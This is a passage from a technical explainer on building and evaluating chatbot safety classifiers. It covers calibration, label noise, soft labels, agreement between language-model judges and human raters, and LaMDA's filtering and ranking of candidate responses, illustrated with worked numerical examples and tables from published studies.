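The classifier takes the context and the response as one text, and marking where the response begins helps. When Dinan and colleagues tested messages whose offensiveness depended on the conversation, adding the context raised their classifier's F1 from 0.590 to 0.664 with the marking, but only from 0.568 to 0.605 without it. The F1 of a much simpler classifier, which averaged the meanings of all the words in its input, fell from 0.371 to 0.236 when the context was added, probably because the extra words diluted the few that mattered. On DiaSafety, where every unsafe response looks harmless alone, Sun and colleagues got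 an F1 of 0.840 with the context and 0.706 without it. Guard models such as Llama Guard also take a written policy as input.

One of the two common ways to get a probability from the model is to add a layer, as Dinan and colleagues did. Their language model turned each text into 768 numbers, and the added layer multiplied each number by a weight and summed the results into a score s. The probability of "unsafe" is then σ(s), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

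Most current guard models answer in words instead. The model scores every word in its vocabulary for how likely it is to come next. As Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, only the scores z of the two possible verdicts count:

P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)) = σ(z(unsafe) − z(safe)).

If "unsafe" scores 5.0 and "safe" scores 2.8, the difference is 2.2 and the probability is 0.90.

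Training compares the probability p with the label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The three replies to the user with the headache give these values.

| Reply | Label y | Probability p | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sympathy only | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B: doubling the dose is fine | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| C: stay within the packet dose, see a doctor | 0 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

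Training changes the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the score s is p − y, so a step lowers reply C's score (slope 0.35) more strongly than it raises reply B's (slope −0.10). If a rater had wrongly labelled reply B safe, its loss would be 2.30 and its slope 0.90. That one label would then influence the step more than the other two replies together, and it would push reply B's score down when it should go up.

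### One model that writes and judges

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to label responses as well as write them. Each training example for labelling consisted of the context, the response, the name of a property and a rating. For the context "What's up?" and the response "not much", the example might end in "SENSIBLE 1", "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". To judge a new response, the system adds the property's name after the response and computes the probability that the model assigns to the rating.

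In the examples that trained LaMDA to rate responses, Thoppilan and colleagues applied the loss only to the rating. Otherwise, an example ending in "UNSAFE 1" would also have trained LaMDA to write the unsafe response before the rating. They used separate examples to train it to write responses, and applied the loss to the response in those.

The design requires little extra computation because LaMDA has already processed the context and the response by the time it finishes generating the response. If the two total 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), a separate classifier would have to process all 500, while LaMDA has to process only a few more for each property, perhaps eight for all four. The savings matter when the system generates several candidate responses and uses the ratings to filter and rank them.

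Using LaMDA to classify its own responses saves the most computation when the alternative is a second model of the same size. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of tokens times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Processing eight tokens with the largest LaMDA, which has 137 billion parameters, therefore takes about four times as much computation as processing 500 tokens with a classifier that has half a billion. A separate classifier can also serve several chatbots, and it doesn't change when a developer retrains one of them.

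### When unsafe examples are rare

If 20 of 1,000 labelled responses are unsafe, a classifier can reach a low average loss while learning little about the unsafe ones. One remedy is to multiply the loss on each unsafe response by a weight w. With w = 49, the 20 unsafe responses have the same total weight as the 980 safe ones.

Weighting also changes what the output means. Where the true probability is p, a classifier trained with the weight does best by answering

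wp / (wp + 1 − p).

When a classifier is trained with weights, a response with a 10% chance of being unsafe scores 0.84, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 2%. A developer could get much the same decisions by training without weights and lowering the threshold to 0.02.

Filling the training set with unsafe examples has a similar effect. *Bielik Guard* describes a Polish safety classifier trained without weights on a deliberately balanced set, in which about 45% of the texts were harmful or potentially unsafe. Suppose a classifier trained on such a mixture gives a response a 90% probability of being unsafe. If only 2% of responses in actual use are unsafe, and they otherwise resemble the ones in training, the true probability is about 18%. Dinan and colleagues trained on nine safe messages for every offensive one, then used separate data to adjust the constant term in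 the score.

Weighting adds no new examples, and collecting them at random is slow. If 2% of responses are unsafe, raters would have to read 50,000 to find 1,000 unsafe ones. Sun and colleagues trained a first classifier on 100 examples they had labelled themselves, sent the responses it scored as most likely unsafe to raters, and retrained it on the raters' labels. They did this three times. This method saves raters' time, but it mostly finds responses that the classifier already scores as likely unsafe.

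Build It Break It Fix It, which Dinan and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a procedure for finding offensive messages that a classifier misses. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the current classifier passed. The researchers retrained the classifier on 1,000 of these, then repeated the process twice, each time against the latest version. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on 3,000 offensive messages that other crowdworkers wrote without having to get past a classifier. Both final classifiers also trained on the Wikipedia comments. The table gives their F1 scores for offensive messages.

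| Test messages | Trained on ordinary offensive messages | Trained on messages that had got past a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Messages that had got past a classifier | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The rounds improved the classifier where it had been weak but made it somewhat worse elsewhere. The classifier trained on provoked failures caught more of the offensive Wikipedia comments (86% recall, compared with 82%) but raised more false alarms (71% precision, compared with 82%).

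In the first round, crowdworkers got past the classifier an average of 4.56 times in five, and by the third round, only 1.6 times. The average rose again to 2.89 when they could reply within a conversation, because the classifier had trained only on single messages and had become more robust only to those.

The offensive messages in those rounds came from people. For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Xu and colleagues had people try to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot and tag each reply as safe or unsafe. The unsafe examples are therefore written by the chatbot itself, like the replies an output filter has to catch. LaMDA's developers combined provoked conversations with natural ones and ones on sensitive topics, so their classifier also learned from ordinary responses. They tested safety only on provoked conversations, so the unsafe rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get an unsafe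 response.

### What wrong labels do

Some of the labels will be wrong. The simplest case is random error, in which each label flips with the same probability η, whatever the response. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out the effect on a classifier whose true error rate is R. The classifier disagrees with a label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Its measured error is therefore

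(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + R(1 − 2η).

If 10% of the test labels are flipped at random, a classifier that is right 95% of the time has a measured error of 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14, so it appears to be 86% accurate. A perfect classifier would appear 90% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time would appear 82% accurate. The flipped labels shrink the differences between classifiers but don't change their order, as long as the flip rate η is below one half and the test set is large. A developer who knows η can solve the formula for R, the classifier's true error rate.

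The same result explains why training can work despite random errors. The decision rule that best matches the labels with random flips also best matches the correct labels, but finding it takes more examples. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the number needed grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the chance that a label is flipped. Compared with having no flips, that is about 1.6 times as many examples at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

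Flipped labels distort a classifier's probabilities more than its decisions. If 10% of labels are flipped, even a plainly unsafe response is labeled "unsafe" only 90% of the time, so a classifier that predicts the label probabilities perfectly never gives a probability above 0.90. A developer who set the threshold for blocking responses at 0.95 would block nothing.

Random errors also distort precision and recall badly when unsafe responses are rare. If 20 of 1,000 test responses are unsafe, a 10% error rate mislabels two of them as "safe" and 98 of the safe ones as "unsafe", so 116 responses are labeled "unsafe". A perfect classifier flags the 20 truly unsafe responses, of which 18 are labeled "unsafe". Its measured precision is 18/20, or 90%, and its measured recall is 18/116, or 16%.

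Raters' mistakes are seldom this random, because some responses are harder to judge than others. Diochnos also covers error rates that vary between examples. If the rate stays below one half for every response, the rule that best predicts the noisy labels is still the correct one. The deceptive responses in the earlier example break this condition, because each rater judged them correctly only 40% of the time. A majority of five would label such a response safe 68% of the time, and a classifier would learn to call it safe. A test set labelled by the same raters would hide the problem, since a classifier that wrongly passed these responses would match 68% of the labels and one that correctly flagged them would match 32%.

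Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random label errors with more systematic ones on a related task. They trained a classifier to sort short messages, for example by the department that should handle them, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. They then replaced some training labels with wrong ones and tested each resulting classifier on the same 1,065 messages, whose labels they left unchanged. For the systematic errors, they always replaced a label with the one that the classifier most often confused with it.

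| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 |
| 20%, with the most easily confused answer | 79.4% | −7.2 |

Systematic errors in 20% of the labels lowered accuracy more than twice as much as the same number of random errors. Accuracy fell to about what the classifier reached with only 564 correctly labelled examples (79.8%). The last column shows that wrong labels also made the classifier less confident than its accuracy justified, which fits the point about probabilities. This may be partly because Khan and Misri also used partly wrong labels to adjust its confidence.

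Khan and Misri's experiment is better evidence for the general warning than for the size of the loss, because each result with wrong labels comes from a single training run and most of the questions had three or more possible answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the nearest equivalent to the systematic errors they tested is mistakes that cluster on one kind of response.

### Training on the share of votes

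A developer who has several votes on each response can train on the soft label instead of the majority. Bielik Guard's developers did this with more than 60,000 ratings by over 1,500 volunteers. The 6,885 texts were users' messages to chatbots and social media posts, not chatbot responses, but the method would be the same. They replaced y in the loss with the share q of raters who said yes:

loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)].

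This loss is lowest when p = q. If 60% of raters call a text hateful, the classifier's best output is 0.6. If that 60% is rounded to a label of 1, the best output is 1, the same as for a text that every rater called hateful.

The distortion is usually smaller than in this single case because a classifier learns from many similar texts. Suppose that 60% of people would call a certain kind of reply unsafe. A majority of five raters would label such replies unsafe 68% of the time, so a classifier trained on the majority labels would learn to predict a probability of about 0.68. With larger panels, the probability would approach 1. With one rater per reply, the labels would average 0.6, so the classifier could learn the correct share, although from noisier examples. Majority voting improves the labels if the other 40% are mistaken, but makes the classifier overstate agreement if they hold a different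 view.

The share of votes is a rough estimate of the true share. When the true share is 60%, the share among seven raters has a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tried to get similar information from a single annotator by asking them to guess how much of the population would consider a response unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or over half.

In testing, the larger version of Bielik Guard predicted the shares with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 12 percentage points. To calculate F1, which needs yes-or-no labels, the developers counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of raters had said so, but counted a prediction of 0.5 or more as a yes. This mismatch can count accurate predictions as errors. For example, if four of seven raters (57%) called a text hateful, a prediction of exactly 0.57 would be a false positive. The larger version's F1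 of 0.791 may therefore understate how well it learned the votes. Testing whether soft labels helped would require comparing it with the same classifier trained on majority labels.

### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For example, about 80% of the responses it gives a 0.8 probability of being unsafe should have the label "unsafe". Calibration alone doesn't make a classifier useful. If 2% of responses are labeled unsafe, a classifier that outputs 0.02 for every response is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones.

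The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts take the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict, called its confidence, and sort the verdicts into M bins, such as 90–100%. Then

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, summed over the bins,

where nₘ is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Suppose that 800 verdicts have an average confidence of 97% but are right 87% of the time, and another 200 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 65% of the time. The ECE is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 percentage points.

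Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine guard models on four sets of chatbot responses. The average ECE ranged from 11.4% for the best model, MD-Judge, to 28.0% for the worst, and they note that anything above 10% usually counts as poor. The main fault was overconfidence. On one set of users' requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. When most scores are near 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few decisions, so the developer has less control over the balance between false positives and false negatives.

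Temperature scaling can make overconfident scores less extreme without retraining. It replaces σ(s) with σ(s/T), where the developer fits T on labelled examples. With T = 2, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.75. Verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 don't change, because each score stays on the same side of 0.5. Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average ECE on responses fell by at most 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine models and rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge.

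Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, changed the classifier's task instead. Their LLaDA-Guard estimates how probable the words of a response would be if the response were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. Its ECE was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 across six datasets was 0.849, slightly above the largest Qwen3Guard's 0.828 and almost the same as WildGuard's 0.848, so the main improvement was in calibration. All these ECE figures depend on the proportion of unsafe examples in the test sets. A developer whose chatbot produces a much smaller proportion of unsafe responses would have to check calibration again on that chatbot's conversations.

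### New kinds of conversation

Classifiers often do worse on conversations unlike those they were trained on. Sun and colleagues tested the classifiers from Build It Break It Fix It and Bot-Adversarial Dialogue on the DiaSafety dataset, averaging the F1 scores for safe and unsafe responses. The two classifiers scored 0.593 and 0.665 respectively, compared with 0.508 for random guessing and 0.857 for a classifier trained on DiaSafety. Sun and colleagues suggest that the older classifiers learned to make little use of context because their training data included many responses that were recognisably unsafe without it.

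Guard models can mistakenly judge the request instead of the response. Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single blank space, which can't be unsafe. Three versions of Llama Guard rated the blank 62–63% likely to be safe, on average, after a harmless request, but only 16–29% after a harmful one. A classifier that makes this mistake is likely to flag refusals as unsafe.

Small changes to a text can make a classifier perform worse. When Bielik Guard's developers altered accents, capitals, spacing and letters in their test texts, the larger version's F1 fell from 0.791 to 0.694. Its recall fell from 84% to 69%, while its false alarms hardly increased.

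Results for newer guard models also vary between datasets. Lek and colleagues measured these F1 scores on responses at a threshold of 0.5.

| Guard model | XSTest responses | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma, middle version | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

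Some of the variation arises because the datasets define "unsafe" differently. WildGuard's developers also compiled the XSTest responses, which may partly explain its high score on them.

ShieldGemma's low score on PKU-SafeRLHF is easier to fix, because the model ranked the responses well but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them. Lek and colleagues also report how well each model ranks unsafe responses above safe ones, averaged over all thresholds. ShieldGemma scored 0.88 on this measure for PKU-SafeRLHF, close to its 0.91 for the XSTest responses. A developer could label a sample of its own conversations and use them to choose a new threshold. If the model had ranked the responses poorly, it would need new training data.

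A developer may not notice the decline. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy drops from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until someone labels new responses. The paper proposes an alarm that goes off when the distribution of scores changes, but its method for adjusting the classifier afterwards often failed in tests. A developer can also train a second model to estimate whether each of the guard model's verdicts is right. In *CorrectGuard* (2026), the best such combination had an average expected calibration error of 20.6% on 13 datasets that the second model had not trained on, so its estimates are a poor substitute for labelling new conversations.

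## Labels written by language models instead of people

People label new conversations slowly, so developers often give the work to a general-purpose language model. They write a prompt containing the rater's question and definitions, the context and the response, and ask for a yes or no. Unlike a classifier, the model can do this without training on any labelled examples.

A language model may replace human raters altogether. In *IndicSafe* (2026), GPT-4o judged the safety of about 60,000 responses in a South Asian test set, and people labelled 5% of them as a check. A model can also decide the label when two raters disagree, or settle a point that their labels leave open. It can also write more training labels than most developers could afford to buy from people. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used models to label 745,641 responses to requests about images.

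### Turning a rater's instructions into a prompt

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, used GPT-3.5 to produce the yes-or-no labels from ABC-Eval. They took 1,634 chatbot responses that people had labelled twice and asked the model about nine behaviours, one at a time. Each prompt contained the conversation so far, the response, a definition of the behaviour and a question, such as whether the response repeated something. The model had to write out its reasoning before its decision, and anything other than "yes" counted as a no.

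GPT-3.5 seemed to misinterpret some of the annotators' instructions, so the researchers cut those and added detail elsewhere until it made fewer mistakes on the practice conversations. The worked examples written for people made its answers worse. As a result, the model and the annotators answered slightly different questions, and some of their disagreement may come from the difference in wording.

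The table compares the two sets of human labels with each other and with the model's labels. F1 here covers only the responses that show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Flagged by people | Flagged by GPT-3.5 | F1, people with people | F1, GPT-3.5 with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets a fact wrong | 122 | 146 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Ignores the user | 170 | 696 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Contradicts or misremembers the user | 151 | 79 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
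| Shows empathy | 618 | 146 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

Accuracy hides most of this gap. In labeling whether a response contradicted the user, GPT-3.5 matched the human labels 88.5% of the time. The two sets of human labels matched each other 90.5% of the time, but a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 91%.

The researchers also read the model's reasoning in 40 disagreements for each behaviour. The most common fault, in 23% of cases, was a lack of everyday knowledge. For example, GPT-3.5 did not flag a chatbot for wishing a user a wonderful trip just after the user had said they had no trip planned. The appeal of using the model was its price, about 2 cents to label one behaviour throughout a conversation, compared with 29 cents to $1.96 for a person.

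### GPT-4 and the DICES raters

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared five newer models with the raters of the 350 DICES conversations (they count 112 raters, slightly more than Aroyo and colleagues kept). The models rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as "unsafe". GPT-4's labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who said "unsafe". The median rater's correlation was 0.51, and GPT-4's was higher than that of about 80% of individual raters.

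The average of three raters, however, had a correlation of 0.72. If raters differ from the general view independently of one another, a correlation of 0.51 for one rater implies about 0.64 for two and 0.72 for three, matching the measured figure. By this standard, GPT-4 tracked the general view better than one rater did, but less well than the average of two would.

Adding more GPT-4 votes probably wouldn't have helped much, because its disagreements with the raters followed a pattern. GPT-4 labeled 27 conversations "safe" that most raters labeled "unsafe". In 17 of these, the user asked for advice and the chatbot gave a bland answer, such as recommending honest communication in a relationship. Most raters labeled another 21 conversations "safe", but GPT-4 labeled them "unsafe", usually because the chatbot had used a stereotype or failed to condemn a hateful remark. Random variation among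 the raters can't explain these differences, since the averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.95.

### Tests from 2026

Recent studies of mental health conversations give very different impressions of how well language models' labels match people's. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, had GPT-4o mini grade a chatbot counsellor's harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted 2 or more as harmful. Two experts judged 100 samples without seeing the grades. The model agreed with one expert 86.8% of the time and with the other 80.0%, but kappa was only 0.327 and 0.387.

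Readers can calculate the counts behind these figures from the published precision and recall, excluding the samples on which an expert was neutral.

| | Harmful according to the expert, and flagged by the model | Harmless according to the expert, and passed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 75 of 82 | 4 of 9 |
| Expert B | 63 of 67 | 9 of 23 |

GPT-4o mini flagged nearly every response that the experts considered harmful, but it also flagged more than half of those they considered harmless. A judge that called every response harmful would have agreed with expert A 90% of the time, more often than GPT-4o mini did. Lee and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4o mini and the experts as strong, and they use the same judge to report that their simulated patients got harmful responses from eight chatbots in 91–99.7% of attempts. Those rates are probably too high, because the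 judge often flagged harmless responses and each attempt ended, and counted as a success, the first time it reported harm.

To test whether a judge favours chatbots from its own company, Lee and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge the same responses as GPT-4o mini. They found no sign of such favouritism. But the two judges agreed on only 41–62% of the responses, depending on the chatbot, so switching judges would change roughly half the labels.

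Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) got better results in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. With clinicians' help, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions and applied them to 64 chatbot responses to users with symptoms of psychosis, for a total of 448 judgements. Two people answered every question (kappa 0.80) and then resolved their disagreements. Against the resolved answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

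Agreement depended more on the wording of the question than on whether one judge or three answered it. On whether the response failed to suggest professional help, Gemini matched the settled answers perfectly. On whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion, the panel's kappa was 0.34. It is easy to check whether a response suggests seeing a doctor, but "embellish" is open to interpretation. Reese and colleagues' raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so a high kappa shows that a model can replace those two raters, but not necessarily a psychiatrist.

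Other comparisons fall mostly between these two. *MME-Safety* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and a majority of human annotators, and *IndicSafe* reports 0.64. *IndicSafe* also reports a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe", but it is only 0.67. The paper concludes that many of the differences are borderline cases, but unless the partial credit was very small, most of the disagreement must come from other cases. Agreement also varies by subject. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), every model tested matched human raters less than 60% of the time on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

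All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models have since appeared. Newer models should make fewer mistakes like the one about the trip. They may not agree more with the DICES raters about whether to allow bland advice from a chatbot, because that disagreement is about what the rules should be.

### Datasets that combine people and models

AEGIS2.0's annotators labelled whole exchanges, so an "unsafe" label doesn't show whether the response was harmful or only the request. Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on the response alone when people had called the exchange unsafe. If people had called the exchange safe, the response was labelled safe too, so the models could not mark it unsafe.

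A classifier trained on the panel's labels had an F1 of 0.75 on WildGuard's test responses, compared with 0.51 for one that used the label of the whole exchange. Crowdworkers had labelled those test responses, so the gain doesn't just reflect agreement between models.

In GuardZoo, language models label every conversation first, and people label only those on which the models disagree. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, collected 32,460 conversations from nine datasets, including AEGIS2.0, BeaverTails and WildGuard's data, and discarded the old labels. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each decided whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of 15 categories it fell into. All three gave exactly the same answer for 20,133 conversations, and that answer became the label. Trained annotators decided the other 12,327. Models alone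 therefore supplied 62% of the final labels, though Mo and colleagues call the result "human-annotated".

Wang and colleagues kept the disagreements between their three judges as information. The judges were guard models. Qwen3Guard gives one of three grades, and the other two answer only "safe" or "unsafe". The researchers sorted the 12 possible combinations of verdicts (3 × 2 × 2) into five levels, with unanimous verdicts at the two ends and split verdicts in the three levels between. To choose the order, they ran the judges on two older datasets and checked how often each combination went with an "unsafe" label.

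People then compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one or called a tie.

| Distance between the two items | Same order as the levels | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 61.8% | 22.4% | 15.8% |
| Two levels or more | 80.2% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The levels roughly follow perceived risk, but they measure how far three classifiers agree, not how much harm a response could do. A crude insult that all three flag goes to the top level, while a response that gives a fatal dose goes to the middle if two of them miss it. Some disagreements may also arise because Qwen3Guard reads only text and can't see the images.

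### Errors that models share

One objection to all three methods is that the models may make the same mistakes, because they learn from similar text and often from each other's labels. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. In AEGIS2.0, for example, Ghosh and colleagues chose the members of their panel and the prompts by how well the votes matched the labels of the WildGuard classifier, which had learned mostly from data generated by GPT-4. This would have favoured panel members that shared any mistakes WildGuard had learned from GPT-4.

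Reese and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of whether two judges make independent mistakes. If they do, the kappa between them should be close to the product of their kappas with the correct answers. The comparison below treats the settled human answers as correct.

| Pair of judges | Expected kappa if mistakes are independent | Actual kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Qwen | 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51 | 0.70 |
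| Gemini and Kimi | 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen and Kimi | 0.68 × 0.56 = 0.38 | 0.58 |

Every pair of models agreed more than they would have if their mistakes were independent, which also explains why the panel was no better than Gemini alone. With independent mistakes and equal numbers of yes and no answers, the panel's kappa would have been about 0.85. The cause isn't clear from these figures. The models may have inherited the same errors, some of the seven questions may be hard for anyone to apply, or the models may sometimes have been right together when the two people were wrong.

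Shared mistakes do the most damage when unanimous labels go unchecked. Suppose three models perform like the raters in the earlier example, who were right 90% of the time on easy responses and 40% of the time on deceptive ones, which made up a fifth of the total. All three models would agree on 64% of responses, and about 7% of those labels would be wrong. When they agreed on a deceptive response, they would be wrong 77% of the time. GuardZoo sends only the disputed cases to people, who would therefore never see these errors, and HaloGuard's audit had a similar gap.

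Models don't share all their errors, as their disagreements over BeaverTails show, and people share errors too. Whether the labelers are models or people, someone can look for shared errors by checking a random sample of the labels on which all the labelers agreed. If 7% of those labels were wrong, checking 500 would reveal about 35 errors.

A person checking a model's labels should choose their own label before seeing the model's. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a trained annotator and a group of six models agreed with a kappa of 0.59 on 2,123 conversations, and the annotator then revised the labels with the models' answers in view. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), the correlation between annotators' ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82 after the annotators revised their ratings with GPT-4's help. After such a revision, nobody can tell whether the annotators noticed real problems they had missed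 or deferred to the model.

### A written policy, applied the same way every time

Defenders of model labels can reply that the realistic alternative is a tired or poorly trained crowdworker, not a perfect rater. A model processes the whole policy for every response, boredom doesn't affect its labels, and nobody has to spend the day reading abuse. The DICES comparison partly supports this, because GPT-4's labels matched the general view better than most individual raters' labels.

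One strong argument for using a language model to write labels is that its mistakes are easier to correct. If a developer sees that its labeling model, like GPT-4, passes bland advice that the policy forbids, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt and relabel everything overnight for a few cents per conversation. With human labels, the developer would have to retrain the raters and pay them again.

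A language model's consistency can make its errors more harmful. Unlike a tired rater, whose mistakes are scattered, a model that misapplies the policy does so in every similar case. Such systematic errors did more damage than random ones in Khan and Misri's experiment. Labels also stay consistent only while the developer keeps the same model and settings. Finch and colleagues got unstable answers from identical prompts when they raised the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

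A model that has passed a blind test seems able to do most of the labelling for narrow factual questions, such as whether a response recommends professional help. For broad questions about harm, the evidence so far favours using models to sort responses and people to decide the doubtful ones.

### What people still have to label

People have to supply the views that a policy is supposed to reflect. Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two racial groups had rated a DICES conversation as less safe, and its answers barely correlated with the real differences. A developer couldn't have learned from GPT-4 how Black users would take the reply about the lynching tree.

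Human labels are also needed to measure the model's errors, and a fairly small number can correct a large set of model labels. Suppose a model labels 100,000 responses and flags 3% as unsafe. People then check random samples without seeing its verdicts. They find that 60% of the flagged responses are unsafe, along with 5 of 1,000 that the model passed. The estimated unsafe rate is

0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 2.3%.

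The model labeled more than a fifth of the unsafe responses in this estimate as safe. That part of the estimate is based on only five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 3%. To narrow the range, the developer would need people to read more of the responses that the model labeled safe, even though nearly all of them are safe.

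## Blocking and ranking responses with the classifier

A classifier can block finished responses, rank them, or make some words less likely as the chatbot writes. LaMDA's developers combined blocking and ranking in a procedure simple enough to apply to the headache example.

### LaMDA's procedure

To answer a message, LaMDA writes several candidate responses. (Before any training on labels, it wrote 16.) The system drops every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, ranks the rest by

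3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

and sends the one with the highest score. Thoppilan and colleagues gave sensibleness three times the weight because this worked well on all their measures.

The table applies the formula to the three replies. The probabilities of being unsafe come from the earlier example, and the other three are also invented.

| Reply | Unsafe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Ranking score |
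|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sympathy only | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.15 |
| B: doubling the dose is fine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| C: stay within the packet dose, see a doctor | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 4.09 |

Reply B has the highest score, so the user receives it unless the safety filter removes it. At the earlier threshold of 0.5, the filter removes B and the user gets C. At 0.3, it also removes C and the user gets A. Here the false alarm leads to a kind but useless answer rather than a refusal, and the user has no way of knowing that a better one existed.

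The extra weight on sensibleness can change the ranking when a livelier reply makes less sense. Suppose a fourth reply jokes about the headache and gets 0.80 for sensible, 0.80 for specific and 0.75 for interesting. It would beat reply C by 2.35 to 2.23 with equal weights, but lose by 3.95 to 4.09 with LaMDA's weights.

A developer could instead skip the filter and add the probability of being safe to the sum. Reply C would come first with 4.74, followed by reply B with 4.30 and reply A with 4.12. If the chatbot didn't write reply C, the user would get the dangerous advice in reply B. A filter prevents this by blocking any reply that fails the safety check, regardless of its quality.

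### What LaMDA gained

Crowdworkers judged responses from the largest LaMDA before and after Thoppilan and colleagues added the classifiers.

| Share of responses labelled | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% |

The share of unsafe responses fell from 12% to 5.4%. People made these judgements, so the gains can't come from the classifiers giving high scores to the responses they selected. Increasing the model's size improved safety less than using the labels did. Without the labels, going from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%, while the finished 2-billion-parameter LaMDA reached 93.8%.

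The "after" column also includes the effect of further training. Thoppilan and colleagues ran the classifiers over 2.5 million turns of conversation from LaMDA's original training data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and trained LaMDA to write responses like those. The table doesn't separate the effects of filtering, ranking, and this training, so a developer who copied only the filter should expect a smaller improvement.

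Developers who filter the training data only have to run the classifier once, instead of on every message. But if the classifier wrongly favours some kind of response, the chatbot learns to write more responses of that kind, and a response filter that uses the same classifier will let them through.

Thoppilan and colleagues say another weakness is that they merged all their safety objectives into one score. A developer who used that score couldn't be stricter about dangerous medical advice than about rudeness. The smaller and larger classifiers in *HaloGuard 1.0* avoid this with a separate threshold for each category of harm.

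### Steering the chatbot as it writes

Ranking can't help if every candidate is bad. If each of 16 candidates independently has a 40% chance of being safe, at least one will almost certainly be safe. But if a hostile conversation lowers that chance to 5%, all 16 will be unsafe 44% of the time.

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, applied the classifier at every word instead. DIRECTOR adds a second output layer to the language model, which estimates for each possible next word how likely the text is to have the desired label if that word comes next. This estimate combines with the word's ordinary probability as

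P(word) = P_language(word) × P_label(word)^γ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and γ sets the strength of the classifier. At γ = 0 the chatbot writes as it would have without one.

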